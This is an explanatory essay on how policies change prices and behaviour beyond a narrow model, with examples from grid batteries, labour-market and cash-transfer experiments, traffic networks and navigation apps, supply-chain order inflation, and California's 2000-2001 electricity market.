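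The British figures also show how quickly a price model can become outdated. A program trained on prices from early 2023 would have learned from a market in which batteries seldom set the price. By the end of 2025 the battery fleet had grown from 2.45 to 6.5 gigawatts (GW), and the government plans for 23 to 27 GW by 2030. Dalton and O'Sullivan estimate that the share of surplus periods in which batteries set the price rises by about 0.55 percentage points with each extra 100 MW. At 23 GW, that estimate would put the share above 100 percent, so the relationship must change before the fleet gets that large.

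*Economics of Grid-Scale Energy Storage in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (Karaduman, 2021) estimates how much treating prices as fixed overstates a battery's revenue. It uses South Australian data from July 2016 to December 2017 to simulate a battery that can deliver 30 MW for four hours, with power equal to about 5 percent of the state's average flexible generation. If the owner cannot foresee prices and the battery does not affect them, it earns AU$23,310 a year for each megawatt-hour of capacity, nearly covering its annual cost of AU$25,270. When the simulation lets the battery's trades move prices, revenue falls to AU$12,380.

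When the gas generators can also change their bids in the simulation, revenue falls further, to AU$11,180. They bid more competitively because storage weakens their market power, which is their ability to profit by raising the price. The formula for the price slope leaves out this response because it assumes that everyone else's supply and demand curves stay the same. A slope estimated before the battery arrives can therefore change with the policy, which is the weakness Lucas identified.

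Fixed prices thus made the battery's revenue look about twice as high as in the full simulation. These figures are simulated, but Karaduman compared the model with a real battery that opened in the state soon afterward. With prices capped at AU$1,000, the real battery earned AU$1.52 million from energy trading in 2018 and the model predicted AU$1.34 million. The two figures are reasonably close, though the comparison covers only one battery.

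### Withholding in California

A single owner in the example would leave capacity above 750 MW unused to protect the spread. Battery owners in California do hold back capacity, but it is hard to tell whether they do so to protect the spread. The state's grid operator requires them to offer their full capacity, but they can still ask a price so high that their batteries are not used, which economists call economic withholding.

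*Comparative Withholding Behavior Analysis of Historical Energy Storage Bids in California* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines bids from July 2023 to October 2024. Battery operators usually asked about $200 to discharge, and much less in the late evening. On one August day, the price spiked between 4 and 5 p.m. The batteries had been charging since the morning, but the operators' average asking price stayed near $550 and the batteries supplied less than 500 MW. Between 6 and 9 p.m., they supplied more than 2,500 MW, although the price had fallen to around $100.

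A price-taker can also have a good reason to wait to sell. Suppose a battery has enough energy for one sale and the price now is £100. Later the price will be either £300 or £60, both equally likely. The expected later price is £180, so the owner should refuse anything less now, even if the battery has no effect on the market. If the later price turns out to be £60, the decision will look like withholding.

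Yinjun-Wang and Udell (2026), in *Battery Bidding under Price Uncertainty in Wholesale Electricity Markets*, show that price-taking batteries may bid high to limit risk when prices are uncertain. In California in 2024, bids to sell averaged $230 above the day-ahead price, and they argue that this gap is not proof of market power. Qin, Lestas and Xu (2024), in *Economic Capacity Withholding Bounds of Competitive Energy Storage Bidders*, find that withholding by competitive batteries can even lower the cost of running the system, because it saves energy for hours when it may be worth more. Ma and colleagues are more critical of the California bids, which they see as mainly an effort to hold back capacity, but they too say that regulators lack a clear benchmark for telling the motives apart. Regulators can't check a battery's bid against a fuel price, as they can a gas plant's, because the battery's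 main cost is giving up the chance to sell at a better price later.

The owner's motive matters when modeling a larger fleet. After expanding from 750 to 1,500 MW, the example's owner would still trade only 750 MW if it accounted for its effect on prices, but would trade all 1,500 MW if it took prices as given. Past bids may fit both motives equally well, in which case they can't show which forecast is right.

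Regulators could limit bids without knowing the motive behind them. *Locational Energy Storage Bid Bounds for Facilitating Social Welfare Convergence* (Qi and Xu, 2025) proposes bid caps that rise when the system operator is less certain about future demand and renewable output. In simulations of a New England grid, the caps lowered system costs by 0.17 percent on average. They also raised storage profits by about 10 percent, so some of the high bids had evidently been reducing profits.

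### How much a strategic owner can cost society

When the price rises in a straight line with demand, the best possible gain to society is at most 4/3 of the gain a profit-seeking owner produces. The example reaches this limit, because the owner's 750 MW produces a gain of £33,750 and the best possible gain is £45,000. *The Welfare Gap of Strategic Storage* (Jiang, Nie and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that the limit holds for any pattern of random demand and for common physical constraints on the battery, such as its capacity and charging speed. In the earlier two-period model of *Battery Operations in Electricity Markets* (2024), the ratio lies between 9/8 and 4/3.

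Competition reduces the loss. For n identical owners, Jiang and colleagues find a ratio of (n + 1)²/(n(n + 2)), which is 9/8 for two owners and about 1.01 for nine. Their model assumes that prices reflect generators' true costs. Where generators have market power, competition among batteries may not be enough. In Karaduman's South Australian simulations, competing batteries raised consumers' gains much less than a battery run for consumers' benefit did.

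The limit also depends on price being a straight-line function of demand. Jiang and colleagues prove that no limit exists if the price can follow any convex curve, meaning one that gets steeper as demand rises. But the ratio stays below 2 when price is proportional to a power of demand.

A small example shows why curvature matters. Suppose a shortage has pushed the price to £1,000 per MW. Each megawatt sold lowers the price by £90 until it reaches £100 after 10 MW and stays there. An owner has 40 MW of batteries and can refill them for £40 per MW. Selling all 40 MW makes a profit of £2,400, while selling only 5 MW, at £550 each, makes £2,550, so the owner does better by leaving part of the shortage unresolved. Society gains £3,675 from the 5 MW but would have gained £6,900 from all 40, almost 1.9 times as much.

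### Why an estimate from calm hours fails in tight ones

Electricity prices curve upward in this way. A grid operator runs the cheapest available generators first. When demand is well below capacity, many generators have spare capacity at similar costs, so another megawatt costs little more than the last. As demand approaches total capacity, only expensive generators have capacity left, and eventually none do. In the formula for the price slope, s′ falls toward zero and the slope rises. If demand does not respond to price either, no price can balance the market and the operator has to disconnect customers.

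Return to the 500 MW fleet on a tight evening, when the price without it would be £300. Generators have nothing more to offer. The most flexible consumers have already cut back, so demand responds by only 5 MW for each £1, and the slope is 1/5, or £0.20. The night market is still calm. If the evening slope holds over the whole 500 MW, these are the results:

| Model | Evening price | Night price | Profit |
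|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prices | £300 | £40 | £130,000 |
| Slope from calm hours (£0.02) | £290 | £50 | £120,000 |
| Actual slopes (£0.20 evening, £0.02 night) | £200 | £50 | £75,000 |

The modeler who allowed for price effects still overstates profit by 60 percent. Averaging the slope over a whole year would hardly help. If 1 percent of hours have a slope of £0.20 and the rest have £0.02, the average is just under £0.022. A model with that slope would fit almost every hour well, but its slope would be far too low for the steep 1 percent.

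A battery can also earn much of its revenue in those few hours. In Karaduman's data, the fuel cost of South Australia's gas and diesel generators ran from about AU$57 to AU$123 per megawatt-hour, but the market price exceeded AU$1,000 about 0.4 percent of the time. Sudden events, such as the failure of a generator or power line, caused these high prices, and the simulation could not reproduce them. Removing the effect of prices above AU$1,000 lowers the real battery's 2018 energy revenue from AU$2.43 million to AU$1.52 million.

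British electricity prices can change abruptly even well short of an emergency. Dalton and O'Sullivan found a median price of £61 when the system had slightly too much power and £110 when it had slightly too little, although gas plants set the price equally often in both cases. A slope measured only in surplus periods would miss that jump. Batteries also set the price less often in the most expensive 5 percent of shortage periods than in shortage periods overall, possibly because many run out of energy after an hour or two. The effect of batteries on routine prices is therefore a poor guide to their effect in a long shortage.

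Modelers can estimate separate slopes for calm and tight hours, but they will have data on few tight hours. A large policy can also change which hours are tight. If enough batteries and cars charge at night, night becomes the time when generating capacity runs short, and past records will contain few nights like that.

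## How price changes reach people outside the model

When a policy changes a market price, everyone who trades in that market faces the new price, including people the policy wasn't meant to affect. They change what they buy and sell, and those changes can move prices in other markets. A partial equilibrium analysis holds all other prices fixed, while a general equilibrium analysis lets every affected price adjust. The two give nearly the same answer for some policies, but other policies help under one analysis and not under the other.

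### From one purchase to other markets

The town's scheme moves 25 MW of car charging and 12.5 MW of household use to the night, which raises the night price from £40 to £47.50 at a slope of £0.20 per megawatt. Suppose that for each £1 increase in price, generators produce 4 MW more and buyers outside the scheme use 1 MW less, which gives that slope. Generators then supply 30 MW of the extra 37.5 MW, and outside buyers free up the other 7.5 MW by using less.

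Those buyers may also affect other markets by switching to substitutes. Suppose 5 of the 7.5 MW belonged to an industrial laundry that works only at night and can heat its water with either electricity or oil. At £47.50 it switches to oil. One laundry has no visible effect on the oil market, but if many firms switched, the oil price would rise, and so would heating bills in homes that burn oil. The effect usually weakens as it spreads, but it also reaches more people, none of whom are included in a model of the power market alone.

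### Transfers and net losses

The cold store in the next town pays £300 more each night because of the scheme. This is a transfer, since the generators that sell it power receive the £300. In a net loss, such as when food spoils, nobody receives what the loser gives up.

If a pound counts the same whoever holds it, transfers cancel when we add up everyone's gains and losses, so the total depends only on how the policy changes the use of resources. Moving the cars replaces evening power with cheaper night power. The price gap falls from £20 to £10 as they move, so each megawatt-hour moved is worth £15 on average, or £375 for all 25. The households' own shifting is worth another £93.75, but it costs them £62.50 in inconvenience if we value that at the £5 per megawatt-hour they require. Society therefore gains £406.25 a night, which excludes the cold store's £300 because that is a transfer.

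This shortcut works only if every price equals both the value of the last unit to its buyer and the full cost of providing it. People who buy slightly more or less because a price has moved then make no difference to the total, since the value and the cost change together. In a market where the two differ, the total changes by roughly

(v − c) × Δq

where v is the value of an extra unit, c is its full cost to society and Δq is the change in the quantity traded. Suppose smoke from the laundry's oil boiler does £30 of damage to its neighbors for each megawatt-hour of heat, and the price of oil does not include this. Then v − c is −£30, Δq is 5, and society's gain falls by £150 to £256.25.

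Missing markets cause a similar problem. The cold store might want to insure itself against higher night prices, or borrow to get through a bad month. If it can't do either, the higher bills may force it to cancel a repair that would have saved £1,000 of stock. The generators' extra income offsets the higher bills but doesn't replace the stock. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved this more generally in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986). When some markets are missing or people lack information, price changes generally affect total welfare as well as its distribution, and some set of taxes and subsidies could in principle make everyone better off. The theorem doesn't give the size or direction of the effect for a particular policy, which must be estimated from data on the markets involved.

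### Wages that adjust to a tuition subsidy

In *General-Equilibrium Treatment Effects* (1998), Heckman, Lochner and Taber asked what would happen if the United States raised college tuition subsidies by $500 and paid for the increase with a proportional tax. Earlier researchers had compared students in places with different tuition and applied the result to the whole country. That method assumes that graduates' wages stay the same however many graduates there are.

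Heckman and colleagues modeled the mid-1980s US economy, with people choosing whether to attend college and wages depending on how many workers have each level of education. In the model, a tuition subsidy raised college attendance by 5.3 percent when wages were fixed, but by only 0.46 percent when wages could adjust. The increase is smaller because more graduates compete for graduate jobs, which lowers their pay relative to other workers and makes college less worthwhile. Both figures are simulated, but the gap stayed large when the researchers changed several of the model's assumptions.

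The gap depends on what students expect. If they foresee the fall in graduates' wages, few extra students enroll even in the short run. If they assume today's wages will last, early enrollment comes much closer to the fixed-wage prediction. A planner who checked that prediction after a year or two, before the new graduates reached the labor market, could therefore find it fairly accurate.

Heckman and colleagues simulated a much larger subsidy of $5,000 to see who gains and loses. The table gives the change in each group's lifetime wealth, in 1995 dollars. The last column also includes the subsidy and the non-financial costs of attending college.

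| Group | Share of people | Change from wages | Change after taxes | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never attend college | 52.8% | +$9,512 | −$24 | −$24 |
| Attend only with the subsidy | 2.5% | −$4,231 | −$13,446 | +$1,411 |
| Attend only without the subsidy | 0.3% | −$46,711 | −$57,139 | −$879 |
| Attend either way | 44.4% | −$7,654 | −$18,204 | +$420 |

Most of these sums are transfers. People who never attend college earn more because workers like them become scarcer, but higher taxes take away almost exactly the same amount. Weighted by group size, the overall changes average about $200 per person, a small fraction of the amounts that move through wages and taxes. The comparison is between two long-run states of the economy, so it leaves out gains and losses during the transition.

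The table also shows why spillovers are hard to detect after the fact. The subsidy changed wages even for people whose education did not change, so an evaluator who used them as a comparison group would wrongly assume that the policy had not affected them.

### Scarce jobs in France, idle shops in Kenya

Researchers can measure spillovers directly by leaving some entire markets untreated. Crépon, Duflo and colleagues did this in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), which studied a French program in which private agencies gave intensive job-search help to unemployed graduates under 30. They randomly assigned 235 local labor markets to offer the program to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers, then randomly chose who would get the offer in each market. About a third of those offered help enrolled.

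Eight months later, among people who had no job at the start, those offered help were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than those in the same areas who were not offered it. But those not offered help were 2.1 points less likely to have one than job seekers in areas without the program. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from the comparison group doing worse.

For every 1,000 participants, a comparison with their neighbors suggests that the program got 57 into long-term jobs, but a comparison with untreated areas suggests only 36. The treated areas also had about 2,300 eligible nonparticipants per 1,000 participants, and an estimated 48 of them missed out on jobs because of the program. The estimated net effect is a loss of 12 jobs. The margin of error includes zero, so the loss is uncertain, but Crépon and colleagues found no evidence of a net gain. After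 a year, the participants' own advantage had also disappeared.

The program did not measurably change wages. It harmed other job seekers because participants reached a limited number of vacancies first, so a world model that tracked every wage would have missed the harm. The researchers' explanation is that employers who cannot quickly expand their premises or management gain less from each extra worker, so better job searching creates few new jobs. Consistent with this, displacement was strongest where work was scarce. In depressed areas during the recession that began in 2008, the program made untreated job seekers 7.7 percentage points less likely to find a long-term job, while elsewhere the effect could not be distinguished from zero.

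Displacement should have increased with the share of eligible graduates offered help, but it did not clearly do so. Eligible graduates made up only 19 percent of young job seekers on average, so even a large difference in the share offered help changed the competition for jobs only slightly. Displacement also appeared mainly among men, for reasons the researchers could not establish. They had no data on ineligible job seekers, some of whom were probably displaced too.

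In rural Kenya, the spillover went the other way. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) studied one-time payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The charity GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, made the payments. The experiment covered 653 villages. In some randomly chosen areas, two-thirds of the villages received payments, and in the rest one-third did. At their peak, the payments equaled about 16 percent of a year's output in the villages that received them.

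Eighteen months after the transfers began, both recipients and households that had received nothing were spending about 13 percent more than they would have otherwise. Recipients spent their money at local businesses, which raised non-recipients' earnings, mostly through wages. Non-recipients' extra spending came from these earnings rather than from gifts or savings. Average prices in local markets rose by only 0.1 percent, so nearly all of the extra spending bought more goods. Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months. That estimate has a large standard error, about $1.40, but the increase in non-recipients' spending is much clearer. An analyst who counted only the recipients would have missed most of the benefit.

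Extra output overstates the gain when people produce it by working longer hours, because they give up free time, which also has value. In Kenya, hours changed too little to explain much of the growth. Many shops and grain mills had often stood idle, and the average non-farm business had fewer than two customers an hour. Serving more customers used this idle time and machinery, so the researchers count most of the extra output as a real gain.

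The direction of the spillover seems to have depended on how easily the rest of the economy could supply more of what participants wanted. Kenyan shops could sell more at almost the same price, whereas French employers offered few extra jobs and American employers, in the simulation, hired more graduates only at lower pay. The source of the money also mattered, because donors outside the area paid for the Kenyan transfers and no local taxpayer had to spend less. Egger and colleagues call their explanation based on idle capacity speculative, and they did not measure capacity directly. They also note that other researchers found price increases of 5 to 7 percent for protein-rich foods after cash transfers in the Philippines, a difference that remains unexplained.

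### Direct, local and price-mediated effects

A policy can affect outsiders through several channels at once. A family that receives cash may lend some to its neighbors while its shopping raises food prices across the district. Park and Yang (2026), in *Decomposition of Spillover Effects Under Misspecification*, show how to separate these channels. They consider a program that treats each household with probability π, and ask how the average outcome changes if π rises slightly. In a large population, the answer is the sum of three effects:

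- The direct effect is the change in a household's outcome when it is treated, with its neighbors' treatment and market prices held fixed.
- The local effect is the change in outcomes when a larger share of a household's neighbors are treated, with prices held fixed.
- The price-mediated effect, which they call global, is the change in outcomes that occurs because treatment moves market prices.

For a single market, the price-mediated effect is

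(extra demand from a treated household) × (price slope) × (effect of a higher price on the average outcome)

with the price slope measured per household. It is close to zero if any one of the factors is. In Kenya, demand rose a great deal, but prices hardly responded.

Park and Yang prove that a researcher can correctly estimate the local effect by modeling only the neighbors, or the price-mediated effect by modeling only prices. A partial model may therefore be accurate about the channel it covers but still give the wrong total effect.

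Park and Yang illustrate this with a simulation based on the Philippine program, in which the outcome is young children's height for their age on a standardized scale. The direct effect is +0.35, the local effect is −1.09, and the price-mediated effect, which works through the price of eggs, is −0.13. The total is −0.87, so giving cash to another 10 percent of households would lower the average score by about 0.09, even though each treated child benefits directly. Park and Yang constructed the network of neighbors from household locations and characteristics, and they describe it as one plausible configuration, so the result is not a finding about the actual program. The local effect would also be hard to estimate precisely in practice, since estimates of it varied between simulated experiments by more than half its size.

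The method suits small changes to a program that already treats people at random. To estimate the effect of prices, it also requires data in which prices vary for reasons unrelated to the program. A grid operator could create this variation by giving customers small random discounts. But estimates for a slight increase in π may not apply to a change as large as moving a whole town from a flat rate to hourly prices.

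### Whether a higher price counts as harm

Anyone who applies Dalrymple's limit on harm relative to doing nothing has to decide whether the cold store's higher bill counts as harm. Counting every loss from a price change would rule out almost any policy big enough to move a price, because a rise hurts buyers and a fall hurts sellers. But if no such loss counts, a policy could pass even though families turn off their heating because they can no longer afford it. Exempting these losses would also treat similar cases differently. The displaced French job seekers would count as harmed because no wage changed, while the cold store would not, even though both lost out because other people wanted the same thing.

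Another test could require total gains to exceed total losses. As long as the cold store can pay its bills, the town's scheme passes, with a gain of £256.25 a night after smoke damage. But this test would accept any loss to the cold store if others gained more.

A specification could instead cap what any one outsider loses. Once the policy is running, nobody can observe what the outsider would have paid without it, so checking the cap requires a model to predict that amount. Suppose the cap is £100 a night. The cold store buys 40 megawatt-hours, so the night price may rise by at most £2.50 per megawatt-hour, and the scheme may add at most 12.5 MW to night demand. Moving fewer cars would not keep the increase within that limit while households pay hourly prices, because households with enough flexible appliances would keep shifting their use to the night until the price gap fell to £5, which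 again adds 37.5 MW.

The operator could put households back on a flat rate and move only 12.5 MW of car charging. Evening demand would then be 102.5 MW, which still overloads the 100 MW line. To protect the line, the operator must move at least 15 MW, which costs the cold store £120. With only these two hours available, no charging schedule meets both limits unless someone pays the cold store at least £20 a night. Moving the 15 MW is worth £255 to society before counting any smoke, so the gain would cover that payment.

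## Responses through congestion and ordering in transport and supply chains

Most roads are free to use, so when too many people want to use one, they wait. A supplier that runs short may keep its price the same and divide the stock among its customers. People respond to delays and shortages much as they respond to prices, but the time drivers lose in traffic is a net loss rather than a transfer.

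### A shortcut that slows everyone down

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can make every trip longer. In an example from *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2012), 4,000 drivers can travel through town A or town B. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes x/100 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road comes first on the route through A and second on the route through B.

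The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. If one route were quicker, drivers would switch to it until the times matched. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) calls this a user equilibrium, in which every route in use between two places takes the same time and no unused route is quicker.

Now suppose the city opens a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. A driver can take the first narrow road, cross the link and finish on the second narrow road. At existing traffic levels, this trip takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes, so a model that holds traffic fixed predicts a saving of 25 minutes. The table shows what happens as more drivers use the link.

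| Drivers using the link | Trip using the link | Trip on either old route | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 min | 65 min | 65 min |
| 500 | 45 min | 67.5 min | 64.7 min |
| 1,000 | 50 min | 70 min | 65 min |
| 2,000 | 60 min | 75 min | 67.5 min |
| 4,000 | 80 min | 85 min | 80 min |

The link is always the quicker choice, so all 4,000 drivers use it and each trip takes 80 minutes. Nobody can gain by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes. Together the drivers lose 1,000 hours compared with having no link. Even a controller that decided who used the link could do little better than the network without it. Sending 500 drivers that way would be best, and would save the average driver about 19 seconds.

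The harm depends on how many people drive. The link shortens everyone's trip when there are fewer than 3,000 drivers, and nobody uses it when there are more than 9,000 because the narrow roads are too slow. If the delay on every road rises linearly with traffic, a new road can raise total travel time by at most a third.

Drivers in the example know every travel time and always choose the fastest route, but *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information* (2020) cites a study of vehicles with GPS units in which only about a third of drivers took the fastest available path. The paradox is also hard to confirm on real roads, because road changes affect how many trips people make. Traffic around Seoul's Cheonggye Expressway sped up after the city removed it, which fits the paradox, but some people may have stopped driving there. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges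 carried more cars, but total crossings fell.

### New lanes and the traffic that fills them

New roads also bring new trips, an effect transport researchers call induced traffic. In *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, Duranton and Turner (2011) found that driving in US cities rises in proportion to the length of interstate highway lanes, and probably slightly less than in proportion for other roads. A simple comparison of cities could be misleading, since governments may build roads where they expect traffic to grow. Duranton and Turner therefore used instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate road building that was not a response to traffic.

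*Does building highways reduce traffic congestion?* (Chang, Indra and Maiti, 2020) reports that 1 percent more interstate highway leads to 1.03 percent more driving. If a city added 10 percent to its lanes and traffic stayed the same, each lane would carry about 9 percent fewer vehicles. At the reported rate, traffic would instead grow by about 10.3 percent, and each lane would be as full as before.

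The extra driving comes from current residents, commercial traffic and people who move to the city. Duranton and Turner found that little of it comes from other roads, so the new lanes do not relieve those roads either. The extra trips presumably benefit the people who make them, so a road can be worth building even if it never reduces congestion. But the prediction that trips will be faster is wrong. As with the tuition subsidy, an early check could miss the error because people take time to move.

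These results may hold outside the United States. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, a commentary that opposes highway widening, reports that research in Europe and Japan also finds an effect of about one. All of these estimates are for added road space. An AI system that gets more cars through the same junctions also makes driving quicker, so it would probably attract some new traffic, but the estimates do not show how much.

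Induced traffic is small where the number of trips is fixed. A parcel company that plans better routes still has the same parcels to deliver that day, and a road that serves only a factory will not fill up if all the workers already drive. The Braess paradox can still occur when demand is fixed, because the number of drivers in that example never changes.

### What navigation apps do to everyone else's trip

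Navigation apps make real drivers more like the ones in Braess's example by telling them which route is fastest. In a Google simulation of Salt Lake City, Arora et al. (2021) found that Google Maps cut its users' travel time by 6.5 percent on average, and by 12.5 percent for those it sent on a different route. The simulation used traffic levels from the Covid-19 pandemic, when congestion was lighter, and users' savings do not show how other drivers fared.

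In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues (2026) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of guided drivers from zero to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. Guided cars followed routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom, and the rest took roughly the fastest route, with random deviations. The outcomes were carbon dioxide emissions and the number of road segments in use. Emissions depend partly on congestion but do not measure travel time.

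In heavy traffic, the first guided drivers reduced emissions in all three cities. What happened at higher shares varied:

- In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80 percent of drivers used an app.
- In Milan, they kept falling all the way to full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom, for a total reduction of 19 to 22 percent.
- In Rome, the best share was 20 percent for Bing Maps and 40 percent for Google Maps. At high adoption, emissions rose above the level with no guidance, by 9.1 percent for Bing Maps and 2.2 percent for Google Maps.

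Spare road capacity could explain the difference between Florence and Rome. Cornacchia and colleagues observe that the apps moved Florence's traffic to a main road that was only moderately busy, but sent Rome's to roads that were already crowded. A TomTom service designed to save fuel followed the same pattern as the others, so choosing the greenest route for each driver did not minimize total emissions.

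The simulated apps concentrated traffic on highways and other major roads, not local streets, and the major roads' share of emissions in Milan rose from 10 to 26 percent. Thai, Laurent and Bayen (2017), in *Negative Externalities of GPS-Enabled Applications*, found the opposite in a model of Los Angeles. As the share of guided drivers rose, total distance driven fell. But many more drivers spent between 10 and 20 minutes on low-capacity roads, according to a passage of the paper in Boing Boing's *GPS routing increases city throughput by shifting traffic jams onto residential streets* (2018). These roads normally carry little traffic, so a small diversion is a large increase for residents.

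The difference may come from how the simulations treat congestion. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps relied on typical traffic and could not react to jams in the simulation. In the Los Angeles model, guided drivers take whichever route is fastest given what everyone else does, so they leave a highway once it fills. Apps with live data also direct drivers off congested highways. In 2017 they sent drivers through the narrow streets of Leonia, New Jersey, and the traffic blocked residents in their driveways. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) collected 90 news articles about such problems, including accidents and pollution, and found that towns had responded with street closures, turn bans and lower speed limits. News reports show that diversion happens, but they overrepresent the worst cases and can't show how common it is.

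Guiding a small share of drivers can produce most of the diversion. In a model of Pasadena, California, *Integration of Information Patterns in the Modeling and Design of Mobility Management* (2017) found that travel times on the highway and the parallel streets became equal when about 17 percent of drivers used an app. Guiding more drivers beyond that point changes little because no route is faster. *Who Breathes the Detour?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Schattdorf, a Swiss village with several parallel routes. Rerouting 5 percent of vehicles every six minutes lowered nitrogen dioxide near homes, and rerouting 10 or 15 percent made no further difference. This result, which comes from a single simulation run, also shows that diversion can help residents by spreading traffic that had been concentrated on a few streets.

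*Stability of Information-Based Routing in Dynamic Transportation Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that some routes can remain congested even when drivers see accurate travel times, especially if drivers react strongly to small differences in those times. Adjusting the displayed times can reduce total delay, but drivers may stop trusting times that do not match their own trips.

Some traffic centers have used partial models to estimate the effects of a diversion before sending drivers around an incident. Chan, Kuncheria and Macfarlane (2022), in *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems*, wrote that these estimates did not include the drivers whom apps would reroute at the same time.

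Evidence from real roads is scarcer because an app company can see only its own users and traffic varies from day to day. The largest field test so far is a six-month Google experiment in ten large US cities, described in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). Google picked about 100 congested road segments in each city and, on some days, had Google Maps steer drivers to alternatives of a similar type that took about as long. This changed under 2 percent of the trips that Google observed. Speeds rose by about 2 percent on the chosen segments and by about 0.35 percent across all affected roads, including those that received the extra cars.

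The experiment compared ordinary guidance with guidance that deliberately spreads traffic out. It shows that giving each driver an individually good route leaves some time to be saved for everyone, but not whether apps help or harm traffic overall. The gain is small, and because the policy was switched on and off from day to day, the experiment could not show whether faster roads would eventually attract more drivers.

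### Inflated orders when stock runs short

Suppliers that can't fill every order commonly give each customer the same fraction of what it ordered. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) showed that this rule leads customers to order more than they need, a response the paper calls the rationing game.

Suppose three shops each need 40 units and the supplier has only 90. If each shop orders what it needs, the supplier fills three-quarters of each order and every shop gets 30. If one shop orders 64 instead, it receives 64/144 of the stock, which is the 40 it needs, and the others get 25 each. If the others also order 64, each shop is back to 30 units, but the supplier records demand for 192 units when the shops need only 120.

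If everyone knew that the supplier had 90 units, orders could keep growing, because each shop's best response would be to order 1.6 times as much as each of the others. In Lee and colleagues' model, shops order before anyone knows how much stock there will be, so a shop that orders too much may have to take all of it. This risk limits how much shops inflate their orders.

For example, suppose the supplier is equally likely to have 90 units or enough to fill every order. A shop loses £4 for each sale it misses and £1 for each unit it can't sell. In equilibrium, each shop orders 80 units, twice what it needs. Ordering one more unit would get the shop an extra quarter of a unit if stock is short, which is worth £1. If stock is plentiful, it would leave the shop with one more unsold unit, which costs £1. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the shop has no reason to change its order. But if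 shops can cancel or return goods for free, unsold units cost them nothing, so they have no reason to limit their orders. Lee and colleagues name generous cancellation and return policies as a cause of the problem.

The supplier now has orders for 240 units. A planning system that treats orders as demand would expand production to match, and a verifier could prove that the plan fills every order. Half the output would be surplus. The expansion would also lead shops to stop inflating their orders, since they order only what they need when they expect plenty of stock. Shops inflate orders mainly when they fear a shortage, so orders swing more than sales. The swings grow along the supply chain if wholesalers also inflate their orders to the manufacturer. Lee and colleagues say that such order data can have "little or even negative" value as information.

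Motorola seems to have mistaken inflated orders for real demand in the 1990s. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* cites a 1995 *Business Week* article on why the company had raised production "way past demand". The same thing could happen in the current shortage of computer memory. Wang (2026), in *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*, reports that demand from AI data centers has reduced the supply of ordinary memory chips, and that one distributor cannot fully supply even its existing customers. The head of the memory company Team Group expects the worst of the shortage to last until mid-2027, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. Sharp price increases discourage some over-ordering, but a manufacturer deciding how many factories to build still should not assume that every order reflects a real need.

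Suppliers can largely remove the incentive to over-order by basing each customer's share on past sales. If the three shops sold equal amounts last year, each gets 30 units whatever it orders, so ordering 64 gains a shop nothing. General Motors, Hewlett-Packard and Texas Instruments had all used this method for scarce products by 1997. The method works less well when demand is changing, because a shop whose customers have doubled still gets its old share. Shops may also cut prices to sell more this year and earn a larger share of next year's stock.

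Manufacturers can also make orders harder to change. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which a buyer submits a forecast 18 weeks before delivery. The buyer can change it by up to 30 percent four weeks later and by up to another 15 percent four weeks after that, when it becomes a binding order. Manufacturers can also ask shops for their actual sales to customers. In the example, those records would be much closer to the true demand of 120 than the order book is, although they would still understate it, because a shop that received only 30 units can't have sold 40.

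## Strategic bidding against electricity market rules: California, 2000–2001

The shops in the last example ordered more than they needed because the supplier treated every order as a real need. California's wholesale electricity market treated bids and schedules in much the same way, and power companies profited from this in many ways in 2000 and 2001. Prices also rose for reasons unrelated to strategy, including a drought and expensive natural gas, and economists disagreed about how much each cause contributed.

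Nobody had formally verified the market's rules, but investigators later obtained the companies' bids, schedules and internal memos. *Final Report on Price Manipulation in Western Markets* (Federal Energy Regulatory Commission staff, 2003) describes the trades in enough detail to match each one to the assumption it exploited.

### How the market worked

California opened its electricity market in April 1998. Its three large private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric, sold most of their gas-fired plants to other companies. State rules required the utilities to sell the output of their remaining plants, and buy all the electricity their customers used, through the new Power Exchange. Each morning the Exchange ran 24 auctions, one for each hour of the next day. Each auction set the price at which supply equaled demand, and every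 successful seller received that price, even if it had asked for less.

A separate organization, the California Independent System Operator, ran the grid. Anyone arranging deliveries, including the Exchange, had to send the operator a balanced schedule, in which planned generation equaled planned consumption. The operator checked whether the power lines could carry the scheduled flows. For pricing, it divided the grid into zones, mainly a northern and a southern one. When schedules exceeded the capacity of the lines between zones, companies scheduling power in the congested direction paid a congestion charge, and those scheduling power in the opposite direction received a payment.

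On the day itself, the operator ran a real-time auction to cover any difference between the schedules and what people used. Its designers meant it to supply less than 5 percent of the state's energy. The operator capped the real-time price at $750 per megawatt-hour until July 2000, then at $500, and from August 7 at $250. *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak, 2002) points out that the cap also limited prices on the Exchange, because buyers would not pay more a day ahead than the maximum real-time price. If real-time offers ran short, however, the operator could buy "out of market" at almost any price to prevent a blackout.

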